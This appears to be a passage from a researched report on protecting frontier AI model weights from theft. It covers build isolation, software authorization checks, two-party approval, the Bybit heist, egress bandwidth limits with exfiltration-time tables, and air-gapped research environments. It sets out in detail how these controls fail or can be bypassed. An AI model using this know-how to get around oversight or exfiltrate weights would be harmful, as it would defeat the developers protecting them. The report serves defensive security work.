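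SLSA disputes several reports that the TanStack packages had Build L3 provenance. npm's provenance reaches L2, and the attack broke three of L3's rules: one build altered a cache that another used, it influenced a later build's environment, and code inside a build obtained the signing identity. SLSA concludes that a platform meeting L3 would have prevented this attack.

That conclusion is right, but it is nearly true by definition, since L3 explicitly forbids cache poisoning. It doesn't show how well any given platform enforces the rule, and it comes from the project that writes the standard. GitHub later closed the direct route into the cache, on 26 June, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* (2026). That probably helps more than advice would. Linsley notes that a researcher had documented this type of attack in 2024, and two years later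 TanStack had still not checked its jobs for the risky setting that let the outsider's code run.

Linsley identifies three weaknesses, all of which the attack needed: outsiders' code could write to the shared cache, the release job trusted that cache, and any code in the release job could obtain a publishing credential. The same day, TanStack emptied its caches, rebuilt the job that had run the outsider's code and pinned the versions of the outside components it used. SLSA reports that TanStack later added phishing-resistant logins and automatic scans of its jobs' configuration.

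Another defence that doesn't depend on provenance is to watch for releases that shouldn't exist. The malware broke TanStack's tests, so both release jobs failed and skipped their normal publishing step, yet new packages appeared. According to SLSA, an alert on that mismatch would have exposed the attack within minutes. But Linsley considers the broken tests lucky, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

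The other defence is for an independent party to build the same source code on separate machines and compare the results. At TanStack the results would have differed, because the second builder wouldn't have had the altered cache. The comparison would probably have exposed the 3CX alterations too, provided the intruder made them on the build servers and not in the source code. This defence works only for software whose builds give identical results every time, and it can't expose a malicious package that both builders download.

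### Google's check before software runs

Google has had the seventh step in place for years. It first publicly described its system, Binary Authorization for Borg, in December 2019 (Google, 2019), and presented it partly as a defence against attackers who have stolen an employee's credentials. Borg decides which of Google's machines run which programs, and it starts more than 4 billion containers (packaged programs) a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025).

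Each service at Google has an identity that determines which data the service may read. The team that owns the service writes a policy for what code may run under that identity, and changes to the policy require review. By default, the code must come from Google's repository and from a verifiable build, and the settings must have gone through the same review as the code. When someone asks Borg to start a program, Borg checks the policy first. If the program fails the check, Borg doesn't start it and withholds the cryptographic credentials it would need to prove its identity to other services, even if the person asking is authorized to run the service.

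An AI developer could protect weights with the same design. Only the model server's identity could read the weights, and only reviewed code from the official build could run under that identity. An intruder on an engineer's laptop then couldn't start a modified model server, even if the engineer starts the normal one several times a day.

The intruder could also submit malicious code and hope that the reviewer misses it, or use the emergency override, which Google needs so that engineers can repair outages quickly. An engineer who uses the override must give a reason, and the system keeps a snapshot of the code and notifies both the central security team and the service's owners. But the unreviewed program is already running by then, so the alert only limits how long it runs. A quick alert is a reasonable compromise for most data breaches, but for weights it is acceptable only if copying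 them takes longer than the security team needs to respond.

The attacker's third option is to exploit an exception to the check. Some services have approved exemptions, and Google acknowledges that it often can't review every change in outside code the way it reviews changes to its own. It also says that human review before deployment doesn't suit "iterative development of machine learning code". It uses alternative controls for that work but doesn't describe them.

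That last exception matters far more to an AI developer than to most of Google's services. Researchers may change a training program dozens of times a day, and they run it on the cluster that produces the weights. Waiting an hour for a reviewer to approve each change would severely slow research. The check is easiest to apply to the servers that run finished models, where the software changes less often, and hardest to apply where staff study and adjust new models. Developers need another protection for that research work, such as an isolated research network.

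The check is also hard to introduce. If it wrongly blocked one container in a million, Google would have 4,000 false alarms a week. Lees and Chuvakin write that Google at first only recorded violations, and that its staff then spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually enforces the rules for new projects almost from the start. Most of its teams already shared one repository, one build system and one way of releasing software, an advantage that many companies lack.

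Google's documents describe how the check works but do not report any attack that it blocked. Google has thousands of engineers and runs billions of containers a week, so the check must block many programs, mostly because of ordinary mistakes. If Google published what it has found among those blocked programs, it could probably provide better evidence than any other company. Until then, the evidence remains fourth-grade, although the system is clearly practical, since it has run at this scale for so long.

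### Has isolation stopped anyone?

Investigators and standards bodies often name isolation as the thing that was missing. Cases in which it demonstrably worked are much rarer.

| Incident | What reached the build or signing system | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2023 | Nothing; the intruder tried and failed | Access controls, firewall rules and security keys kept the intruder out |
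| OpenAI, March 2026 | A malicious package, in the signing job | The job's timing probably protected the certificate; OpenAI blamed the configuration |
| Grafana Labs, May 2026 | A malicious package, on build machines | The intruder didn't reach production; nobody has explained why |
| TanStack, May 2026 | An outsider's code, through a shared cache | SLSA blames the lack of isolation between builds |
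| 3CX, 2022–23 | An intruder with stolen logins | The intruder altered the software; the investigators name no missing control |

Only Cloudflare's case provides first-grade evidence, because its logs show failed attempts to get into the build system. The case supports keeping intruders out of that system, but it doesn't show whether builds can be isolated from one another or what happens once an intruder gets in.

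The Grafana Labs breach doesn't clearly show that isolation works. The intruder who used the credential the company had failed to replace also made changes in its repositories, but never reached the systems that serve its customers. Grafana Labs reports that Mandiant found no tampering in the code delivered to users. But the company doesn't credit isolation or any other control with this, and it doesn't describe any attempt to reach production systems. The intruder demanded a ransom for the copied source code and may not have wanted anything else. Afterwards, Grafana Labs reopened each repository for changes only once staff had reviewed it and switched it to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

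OpenAI's signing job comes closer, because a simple form of isolation may have limited a recorded attack. OpenAI says the certificate "likely" survived because the job received it only when it was needed, but doesn't say whether anyone had designed the order of the steps to protect it.

The evidence that isolation is needed is stronger than the evidence that it works. The 3CX and TanStack attacks show that attackers can turn a poorly isolated build system against its owner, starting from a home computer or from no access at all. The argument that L3 would have stopped the TanStack attack is unusually strong for a counterfactual, because we know each step the attacker took and the rule that forbids it. But nobody has yet published an account of an attacker who got inside one build on an L3 platform and could go no further.

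Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had a secure build pipeline with signature verification, based on SLSA, but didn't say which SLSA level the pipeline meets. After the TanStack incident, an outside reviewer should first ask whether it meets L3 or only L2.

Isolated builds still depend on the people who administer the build platform. SLSA describes the move from L2 to L3 as a shift from trusting each developer to trusting the platform. On GitHub, for example, projects can reach L3 by using a shared build procedure that individual developers can't edit, but whoever controls that procedure can affect every build. An intruder who took over the laptop of one of those few people might be able to change the build system's own rules, unless that change also needed a second person's approval.

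## Requiring a second person's approval

If changing the build system's rules requires two people, an intruder can't change them with just one administrator's laptop. Anthropic applies the same idea to model weights, and Google to much of its production environment. But in February 2025, thieves emptied a wallet at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, taking about $1.5 billion, even though three people had to sign each transfer from that wallet.

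### How an employee gets access

Anthropic described its "two-party control" in May 2025. An employee who needs the weights goes through four steps:

1. The employee authenticates with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person authorises the request when the employee makes it, so an old approval doesn't count.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

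The security key keeps out someone who has only a stolen password. The colleague can check the stated reason for the request, and works on a machine that the intruder may not control. Because access expires, no one keeps standing rights like those of CircleCI's engineer. Anthropic adds that the arrangement makes monitoring easier, since fewer people have access at any moment.

If a colleague rightly approves an employee's request for access to do real work, an intruder already on the employee's machine may be able to use that access until it expires. If the employee has access for 8 hours a week (an invented figure), the intruder can use it for only about 5% of the week. That is a major obstacle if the intruder needs the weights today, but it matters much less if the intruder can wait. CircleCI's intruder was on the engineer's laptop for six days before the theft.

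Anthropic claims only that two-party control makes a thief who takes over any one account less likely to reach the weights. Its security standard doesn't cover dishonest employees who are entitled to request the weights, whom it calls "sophisticated insiders."

### An old rule in a new place

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023) proposed two-party control for AI developers. It cited review rules in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance, and vaults that open only with two people's keys. It also said that major technology companies already used two-party control against the most advanced attackers. Anthropic later listed two-party authorisation among the practices it had adopted from other security-conscious organisations.

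Google had published a detailed account by March 2020, in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, by Adkins, Beyer and colleagues. Its chapter *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, recommends requiring a second person's approval to guard against mistakes as well as attacks, because the second person also catches typing errors.

The 2023 proposal called for two-party control over every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, with nobody holding permanent access to critical systems. What Anthropic described in 2025 was narrower, covering employees who need the weights.

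Neither company describes a case in which a second approver stopped an intruder. Such cases may well have gone unreported, because a refused request can look like a misunderstanding and a company has little reason to publish one. Anthropic hires outside testers to attack its systems, but its 2025 report doesn't describe how two-party control held up against them. The evidence for the control is therefore of the fourth grade. Its basic logic is sound, since an intruder with only one account can't approve their own request if the software works properly. The doubts are about the second person, who may be working on a compromised machine or may approve a request they don't understand.

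### Access, code changes and single commands

A second person can approve three quite different things, and companies often describe them all as multi-party control.

| What the second person approves | Example | What they can check | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for a period | Anthropic's permission to use the weights | Who is asking, and why | What the person does with the access |
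| A change to code | Review before a build | The exact change | What else gets into the build |
| A single command | A request to delete certain files on a server | The exact action | Whether many small actions add up to something harmful |

Google (2024) uses all three. For access, an engineer listed as eligible for a role gets its powers only after a colleague approves temporary membership, which typically lasts less than a day. For the most sensitive services, the request must also refer to an ongoing emergency.

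For single commands, Google puts a program between the engineer and the server. One version, called the Tool Proxy, checks each command against a policy, records it and can require a colleague's approval. Harmless commands, such as listing how much memory a service uses, can go through at once.

Barrett and colleagues prefer narrow approvals where practical, because the approver can be much more confident about what they are authorising. "Copy this model to that server in the cluster" is easier to judge than "give this researcher access until tonight". A narrow approval also leaves less for an intruder to exploit. But research is unpredictable, so a researcher may not know in the morning which commands they will need by the afternoon.

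Anthropic's 2025 report describes the first two kinds. The company controls access to weights, requires extra reviews for some changes to the repositories that hold weights and security systems, and assigns particular teams to own critical parts of the code.

### When both machines fall together

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 2% chance of controlling any given employee's machine. If the chances are independent for the requester's and approver's machines, the attacker's chance of controlling both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. Requiring a second person's approval therefore cuts the risk by a factor of 50.

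Two machines at the same company usually have a great deal in common, though. Write *p* for the attacker's chance of controlling each machine and *r* for the correlation between them. At *r* = 0, knowing about one machine tells us nothing about the other, and at *r* = 1 they always fall together. The chance that the attacker controls both is

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the probability that both machines are compromised if the compromises are independent. The second is the covariance, which measures how much the actual probability exceeds the first term.

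| Correlation *r* | Attacker controls both machines | Chance for the approver's machine, if the requester's has fallen | Reduction in risk from the second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 2% | 50 times |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 12% | 8 times |
| 0.3 | 0.63% | 31% | 3 times |
| 1 | 2% | 100% | None |

At *r* = 0.3, the sum is 0.0004 + 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.0063. That is nearly 16 times the figure for unrelated machines, even though each machine is just as secure as before.

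Correlation comes from whatever the two machines share. If they run the same software, one flaw can expose both. If the same administrators manage them, a thief with one administrator's login may control both. A malicious package can reach everyone who installs it. The TanStack campaign, for example, infected two employees' machines at OpenAI. At Binance, attackers used one internal AI tool to take over two engineers' machines. We don't know *r* for any AI developer, but these cases suggest that assuming it is zero would be a mistake.

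Adding more approvers does little to reduce the risk when a single cause can compromise all their machines. Suppose the whole correlation of 0.3 comes from one event, such as a malicious package that infects every machine at once. Adding a second approver, which brings the number of machines to three, then reduces the risk only from 0.63% to 0.61%. If the machines were compromised independently, it would reduce the risk from 0.04% to 0.0008%.

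A large pool of approvers weakens the control even when the machines are unrelated. If any of 19 colleagues can approve a request, an intruder on the requester's machine needs only one of their machines to be compromised too, and the chance of that is about 32%. If the system picks the approver at random, the chance for a single request drops back to 2%. An intruder could keep sending requests until the system picked the compromised colleague, but the other colleagues might become suspicious.

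Barrett and colleagues call the shared workstations the "key weakness" of multi-party approval, because an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise all of them. One old solution is to give each person a second, more secure computer for sensitive work. Google found that people end up wanting the same features on both computers, and that the second ones are expensive to maintain.

Google's alternative is to make the requester confirm very risky operations on a locked-down phone. When the server receives a request from the workstation, it calls a separate service that shows the operation on the requester's phone. The server carries out the operation only after it receives a signed confirmation. People tolerate restrictions on a phone, such as a short list of permitted apps, that they would reject on a workstation.

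Phone confirmation protects against an attacker who controls many workstations, but a dishonest employee would simply confirm. Requiring a second person's approval protects against that employee. Barrett and colleagues recommend combining the two, and the extra inconvenience seems well worth it for model weights.

### Three signatures at Bybit

Bybit kept a large store of cryptocurrency in a "cold" wallet, which is meant to stay offline except when the company moves funds. Each transfer needed signatures from three authorised people. They prepared and reviewed transfers on a web page run by Safe, a company that provides wallets with multiple signers.

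The attack began on the laptop of a Safe developer, whom Safe described as one of very few staff with higher access. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), which relays findings by Safe and the security firm Mandiant, the developer downloaded a malicious software project on 4 February 2025, probably after being tricked into it. The intruders hijacked the developer's Amazon cloud sessions, which had already passed multi-factor login, and timed their activity to match the developer's schedule.

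Andersen reports in *Safe Wallet releases update on $1.5b Bybit hack, lists new security enhancements* that the attackers entered Safe's cloud systems the day after the infection. Two weeks later they altered the web page. The Daily Hodl (2025) quotes an investigation by the security firm Verichains that dates the change to 15:29 UTC on 19 February and the theft to 14:13 on 21 February. For nearly 47 hours, the page worked normally for everyone else while set to act on Bybit's next transfer.

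Bybit's staff then set up what they thought was a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the page showed this transfer but sent a different request for signature. That request replaced the program controlling the wallet with the attackers' own. All three signers approved it, including Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou.

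The attackers emptied the wallet and removed their code from Safe's page within about two minutes. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean group. Bybit (2025) reports that the investigators it hired found no sign that anyone had compromised its own systems.

The three signers were separate people, but they all relied on the same web page to see what they were signing, so the attack worked without a stolen signing key or a forged signature. A fourth or a tenth signer would have seen the same false transfer, because the correlation between the signers' web pages, in the calculation above, was 1.

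The signers had one independent source of information, their signing devices, which can show the request they receive. The altered request differed from a normal one, but Rivas and colleagues found that the differences were in technical fields few people could interpret, such as a value that had changed from 0 to 1. Even someone who noticed the change might have thought it normal, because Bybit had approved a similar-looking request on 14 January. Andersen adds that Zhou couldn't see the full details because Safe's software didn't work with some of Bybit's other security services, a problem Bybit had known about for months.

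Suppose each signer independently had a 5% chance (another invented figure) of spotting the problem on the device. With three signers, the chance that at least one would spot it would have been 14%, and Bybit would have needed 45 signers to reach 90%. If a readable display had raised each signer's chance to 60%, the chance with three signers would have been 94%.

At Safe, one developer's access was apparently enough to change the page that every signer relied on. An AI company could make the same mistake by requiring two people to approve access to the weights but letting one person change the approval tool.

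### Giving approvers something they can read

After the theft, Safe rebuilt its systems and replaced its credentials, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Safe also began checking that each signature matches the transaction the page submits with it. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that the live service now rejects a mismatch like the one in the Bybit attack. This is third-grade evidence, and the repair is narrow because an intruder who controls the page could still change what it displays.

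Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) lists nine security audits and more than 50 new measures, including a procedure in which security experts supervise each authorisation from start to finish. An expert helps only if they can check what the signature will do without relying on the same page as the three signers.

Several fixes are meant to provide that separate view. *Safe Tx Hash Verifier for Mitigating UI Spoofing Risk* describes an offline tool that calculates a transaction's hash without using Safe's servers, so a signer can compare the result with the hash on the signing device. This works if signers do it, but Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) estimates that a rigorous check across several devices takes several minutes per transaction, and says that few users, if any, do it routinely.

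Trail of Bits, a security company, prefers a standard called EIP-7730, under which the maker of an application publishes a file that signing devices use to describe its transactions. The device displays a sentence such as "Swap 0.5 ETH for minimum 800 USDC" instead of rows of digits. An intruder who controls the signer's computer can't alter that sentence without also breaking into the device.

This design is much better, but it also has a shared dependency. The files go into a central registry, where the device maker Ledger reviews them. Getting a misleading file through that review would be considerably harder than altering one web page, but anyone who did so could deceive every signer at once.

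Companies can also rely less on what people see by using an internal service that compares each signed transaction with preset rules, as Rivas and colleagues suggest. Such a service might have stopped the Bybit theft. A rule that allowed only simple transfers to Bybit's own wallets would have blocked the request no matter how many people signed it. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recommends delaying large withdrawals to leave time to review them and freeze the funds. Fixed rules are probably more reliable here than software that looks for unusual behaviour. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* warns that transactions obtained by deception may look normal to such software.

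For weights, the server that will carry out the request should write the description the approver reads and send it to a separate device. The description needs to name the requester, the model, the destination and the time limit in ordinary words. None of these fixes is recorded as having stopped a later attack of the same kind, so the evidence for them is also of the fourth grade, except for the check that Rivas and colleagues tested.

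### Habit, delay and emergencies

People who approve requests all day may stop reading them. Suppose 50 researchers each make two requests a day, or about 25,000 a year in total, and one of those comes from an intruder. An approver who has seen thousands of legitimate requests has little reason to expect that one. An intruder who has read an employee's messages could also make its request believable. And some approvers will find it hard to refuse a manager who asks in person.

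Barrett and colleagues write that a company should make sure "the technology and social dynamics allow someone to say no" before it builds an approval system. They suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful request to a security team afterwards and having independent staff audit some or all approvals. They also recommend reasons that software can check, such as the number of an open support case, because a free-text reason is easy to invent.

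Auditing approvals afterward is less useful for weights than for most things, because a thief may already have the file by the time auditors find a bad approval. Auditors who check a random 10% of approvals also have only a 10% chance of finding a single bad one. Reducing the number of requests is more promising. Google's narrow tools largely remove the need for temporary access to its most sensitive roles, so requests are rare enough for a security team to examine every one. For code, Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially minor updates to changes that people have already approved. This gives reviewers more time for important changes, but if Claude misses a certain kind of malicious change once, it will probably miss it again.

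Staff are most likely to complain about delay. A researcher who needs ten approvals a day and waits ten minutes for each loses more than a fifth of an eight-hour day. A single approval that lasts all day takes only ten minutes, but an intruder on the researcher's machine can use it all day too. Google compromises by requiring approval only when a command could do harm. Developers can do something similar by letting researchers query a model freely but requiring approval to read its files.

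If the approval system breaks, engineers need a way to bypass it so they can repair it. Google calls this "breakglass" access. Barrett and colleagues would limit it to the team responsible for keeping services running and to rooms with extra physical security. They would also monitor every use and test the mechanism regularly. They warn that, without care, people can start using emergency access routinely.

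For its most critical services, Google requires a second person's approval even in an emergency. The exception is a lockout, when nobody could otherwise get in. Google stores the keys for lockouts offline in tamper-resistant hardware, where an intruder on an employee's laptop can't easily reach them, and logs the complete session when someone uses them. An AI developer could be even stricter about weights, because fixing an outage rarely requires an engineer to copy the model.

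Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls in general. Each bypass may let someone reach the weights without a second person's approval.

### Programs with standing access

Two-party control applies when a person asks for the weights. Programs such as model servers have standing access, so an intruder who controls one of them doesn't need to make a request.

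Google's main approach is Binary Authorization for Borg, in which the second person approves a program's code and settings. Two-party control over weights then depends heavily on the build system.

Barrett and colleagues also recommend giving each program a narrow task. Their example is a program that updates the settings on a company's web servers. If it can log in to the servers and do anything there, a thief with its credentials controls them all. If it can only deliver settings files that a separate system has signed, the thief can't use it to install malicious settings. A program that moves weights between clusters could work the same way, with a fixed list of destinations that it can't change.

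Some people may also have standing access. Anthropic's standard mentions people with "persistent access" to systems that process model weights when it sets out which insiders are out of scope. Someone with this access doesn't need a colleague's approval to use it, and neither does an intruder on their laptop. An outside reviewer should ask how many people have it.

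## Keeping weights off employee machines and limiting outbound data

Anthropic's second approver decides whether an employee may use the weights, but if the employee receives them as a file, the employee or an intruder on their laptop can keep that file after the permission expires. A company can avoid this by keeping the weights on its own servers, letting researchers use them only through narrow interfaces, and limiting how fast data can leave those servers.

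### Using a model without holding a copy

Most work with a model doesn't require a copy of its weights. Someone who chats with a model exchanges text with a server, and the weights stay there. Researchers need more access than that, and RAND suggested three arrangements for them.

A company can give researchers a few functions that its security team has reviewed. To adjust a trained model, for example, a researcher could use one function that runs data through the model and returns the last layer's output, and another that takes corrections to that output and works backwards through the model. The functions have to be hard to misuse. Even without a copy command, a function that returned a single weight on request would let someone copy the whole model by calling it enough times.

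A company can instead let researchers run any code they like on a server that limits the total amount of data that can leave it. RAND's example allows 400 kilobytes an hour, which comes to 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte model. RAND suggests keeping the total below about 1% of the model a year.

It also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with at most 50 such accounts. For a one-terabyte model, a single researcher would need 83 years to take out all the weights, but 50 accounts together could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model. The quota therefore works well against an intruder who controls one account, but much less well against one who controls many, for example through a malicious package that most of the research team has installed.

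Researchers who need to run any code and see any output can work in a room where the computers have no outside connections and nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices. They can leave only with what they remember or write down, so the lab doesn't need to restrict their code or outputs. RAND thought this promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but expensive and hard to scale.

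An intruder on a researcher's laptop could still use the researcher's account to query the model and run jobs through the reviewed functions or the output-limited server. The company could end this access by disabling the account, but it can't disable a stolen copy of the weights.

The Meta and Mistral leaks support keeping the weights in one place, because the outsiders who received those models would have had no file to leak if they had used them through an interface. But the leaks don't show how well an interface would hold up against a capable intruder. No public account describes an interface stopping an attack, so the evidence for these interfaces is fourth-grade.

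The main objection is that researchers would have to change how they work. RAND notes that many existing workflows need full access to the weights, including those that use popular software for debugging and for interpretability (the study of how models work inside). None of that software works under any of the three arrangements without modification.

### RAND's rules, level by level

RAND's requirements for storing and using weights get stricter at each security level, and each level includes the rules of the levels below it.

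| Level | Storage and copies | Interfaces | Protection in transit and in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Weights stay inside the company, with encryption where practical | Only relevant groups of employees have access | None specified |
| SL2 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops; the company blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them | Employees need a hardware security key | Encryption whenever weights cross a public network |
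| SL3 | A few central locations on dedicated machines; employees can't make extra copies | One of the three arrangements above; nobody has permanent access | As at SL2 |
| SL4 | A physically separate system, with hardware limits on output | Special hardware that accepts only simple requests | Confidential computing |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that can't output the weights | Outside connections to the isolated network only for critical production uses | Constant running time, so that timing reveals nothing about the weights |

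The ban on storing weights on laptops comes early in this list, at a level meant to stop only opportunistic attackers. Even so, in *Security*, a talk dated 30 May 2025, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Thiergart expected companies to scale this back, and estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

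Thiergart named no company and gave no numbers, and the remark is now 18 months old. But Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works with frontier developers on security, and so was in a good position to know. An intruder who took over a laptop with a copy of the weights would already have them, so most of the controls in the rest of the chain would be irrelevant.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some said weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number sharply, for instance to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 100 people to run their own code on output-limited servers, 50 to use an isolated network and 20 to make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. RAND thought better interfaces would ease the disagreement,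 since fewer people would then need direct access.

The experts agreed overwhelmingly about confidential computing, which protects data while a program uses it. Ordinary encryption doesn't cover that stage, as the CircleCI breach showed. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts the data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read.

RAND adds three conditions for weights. The protected area must create the decryption key itself and never release it. It must run only code that the company has audited and signed, and that code must output only the model's responses. An intruder with administrator rights over the server would then find only encrypted weights.

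In mid-2024 RAND expected confidential computing to be feasible soon but didn't consider it ready for production, and the versions for AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, reports that gaps remain. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, the protection depends on the server's main processor, and commercial designs still don't aim to withstand physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes special hardware to protect weights where confidential computing isn't strong enough, such as in highly sensitive national security settings.

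### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Egress bandwidth control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a file has *S* bytes and the limit is *R* bits per second, copying the file out takes

*t* = 8*S* / *R*

seconds, because each byte has 8 bits. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

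| Limit on outbound data | One terabyte | A usable copy a tenth of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days |
| 5% of a terabyte per year | 20 years | 2 years |

The last row is RAND's example of an SL4 limit, which works out at about 13 kilobits per second for a one-terabyte model. The right-hand column is there because published research shows a useful copy can be much smaller than the original file. RAND advises companies to assume the effective size is at least ten times smaller, and preferably to allow a larger margin.

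Unless the limit on outbound data is extremely low, the defender also has to notice the theft before it finishes. In the breaches at CircleCI, LastPass, Okta, Cloudflare and Microsoft, the defenders took between 9 and 82 days to find the intruder. If each intruder had started copying a terabyte on the first day at 1 megabit per second, every company would have found its intruder before the copy finished. At 10 megabits per second, only Cloudflare would have done so, and only by a few hours. If a tenth of the data was enough for a useful model, only Cloudflare would have been in time even at 1 megabit per second, by the same few hours.

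A limit on outbound data can also make theft easier to notice, because a thief who uses most of the allowance changes the normal pattern of traffic. Using only a little of it makes the theft take even longer.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had "preliminary" controls of this kind. It described them as more unusual and experimental than most of its other measures, which it considered established practice. While working on them, the company had already had to learn how data leaves its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to be low enough that even an intruder deep in its systems would find it very difficult to steal weights before anyone noticed. It didn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies.

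### Where the limit can fail

A limit on outbound data has to cover every exit. The thief at LastPass took a backup, and an AI developer's weights may also leave its main cluster when it sets up a new data centre or gives a cloud partner a copy to run. If ten exits are each limited to 1 megabit per second, together they allow 10 megabits per second, which cuts the time needed to send out a terabyte from 93 days to 9.

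For this reason, RAND's SL4 limit applies to the total across all connections. RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for instance through cables that can't carry data faster than it allows, since an intruder with administrator rights might be able to change a software setting. It also bans phones, laptops and USB sticks near the servers, because a network limit doesn't stop someone from copying data onto a device and carrying it out.

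RAND's SL5 limit is oddly looser than its SL4 limit. It allows 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network, or 600 gigabytes a year, which is 12 times the SL4 allowance for a one-terabyte model. The other SL5 rules make up for at least some of this. Several people must approve each transfer, and the data must leave on storage devices that can hold no more than a hundredth of the weights.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Who is right depends partly on how much data a system legitimately needs to send. At about 4 bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens of text per second, enough for about 600 people receiving 50 tokens per second each. That may be plenty for an internal research system.

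A public chatbot sending text at that speed to a million people at once would need 1.6 gigabits per second, enough to carry out a terabyte in under an hour and a half. A company can split this traffic among many clusters, but each cluster holds its own copy of the weights, and an intruder who reached several could take a different part from each. So bandwidth limits suit training and research systems best. Servers that answer the public also need a check on what leaves, such as RAND's special hardware that accepts only simple requests.

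No public account describes a bandwidth limit that stopped someone from stealing weights, so the evidence for this control is fourth-grade. The arithmetic is certain. The doubts are about whether the limit covers every exit and whether the company would detect an attempt, and a company can test both. RAND recommends placing software next to the weights to constantly try to send data to the internet, and having a team look for ways out from the same place. If a developer published the results of such tests, they would be third-grade evidence.

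### Anthropic tries out an isolated network

A company can also keep weights on an air-gapped network, which has no link to any other network, so an intruder on an ordinary laptop can't reach them remotely. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to do this, and that its bandwidth controls were a step in that direction.

Anthropic tested the idea in 2026. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), it proposed a small "mock secure research environment" in February as one of several possible projects. In April it chose the project and gave itself until 15 May to list the necessary components and make a first estimate of costs and timelines. The plan was to simulate isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. Anthropic didn't select another candidate, a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout its research and development.

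On 5 May Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September so that the people involved could work on more general security improvements. It also said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might be developed.

By October, Anthropic had a prototype. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) explains in an update dated 19 October that most of the effort went into building test environments and running real workloads in them to find out how much they would reduce productivity. Anthropic did not concentrate on matching physical security because it prioritized other work. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. It planned to run inference systems, which use finished models to answer requests, in isolated environments "in the near future".

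This is considerable progress in five months, but Anthropic hasn't published what the tests found about productivity. The prototype was mainly meant to find this out, and lost productivity is also the main argument against isolation. Losing 5% of researchers' output would seem a small loss compared with the value of the weights, but a company in a close race would probably refuse isolation if it meant losing half.

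Anthropic has not said that its scepticism in May was mistaken. Inference is the easier place to start, as with Google's check on software. It is unclear what "isolated" will mean for inference, since a system that answers customers needs some connection to the outside world. The prototype tested whether staff could work in such an environment. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone tried to break into it, so the prototype provides no third-grade evidence about security.

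### What the SL5 standard asks of employees

The SL5 standard describes a much more complete version of the same idea. Its task force includes about 100 technical contributors, among them security staff from frontier AI companies, and wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 of the standard, dated March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

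The standard puts all of the company's most sensitive work on an air-gapped network. Inside this network are "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas for the systems that need direct access to the weights. In this design, a researcher who wants to run an experiment on a model would go through roughly these steps:

1. The researcher goes to a hardened room with interlocking doors, no wireless devices and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. The room can be in an ordinary city such as San Francisco, connected to the data centre by encrypted links.
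2. Only people with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else needs a continuous escort.
3. The researcher writes and tries out code on the wider air-gapped network. Interactive coding inside an enclave is forbidden, so the code has to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it can run on the weights.
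4. The results leave the enclave through a connection with a physical speed limit. Anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted storage media.

Operations on the weights themselves also need two people's authorisation, and at least one of them must have the highest clearance.

Employees' everyday laptops are not used in this process. Any machine with network access to the protected information must be inside one of the hardened rooms, so an intruder who took over a laptop at an employee's home would have no route to the weights. Of the publicly documented designs, this one addresses the route from an employee's machine most thoroughly. RAND's 2024 version of SL5 called for nearly all work with the isolated network to happen on site, whereas the new standard allows distant offices but has stricter rules for code.

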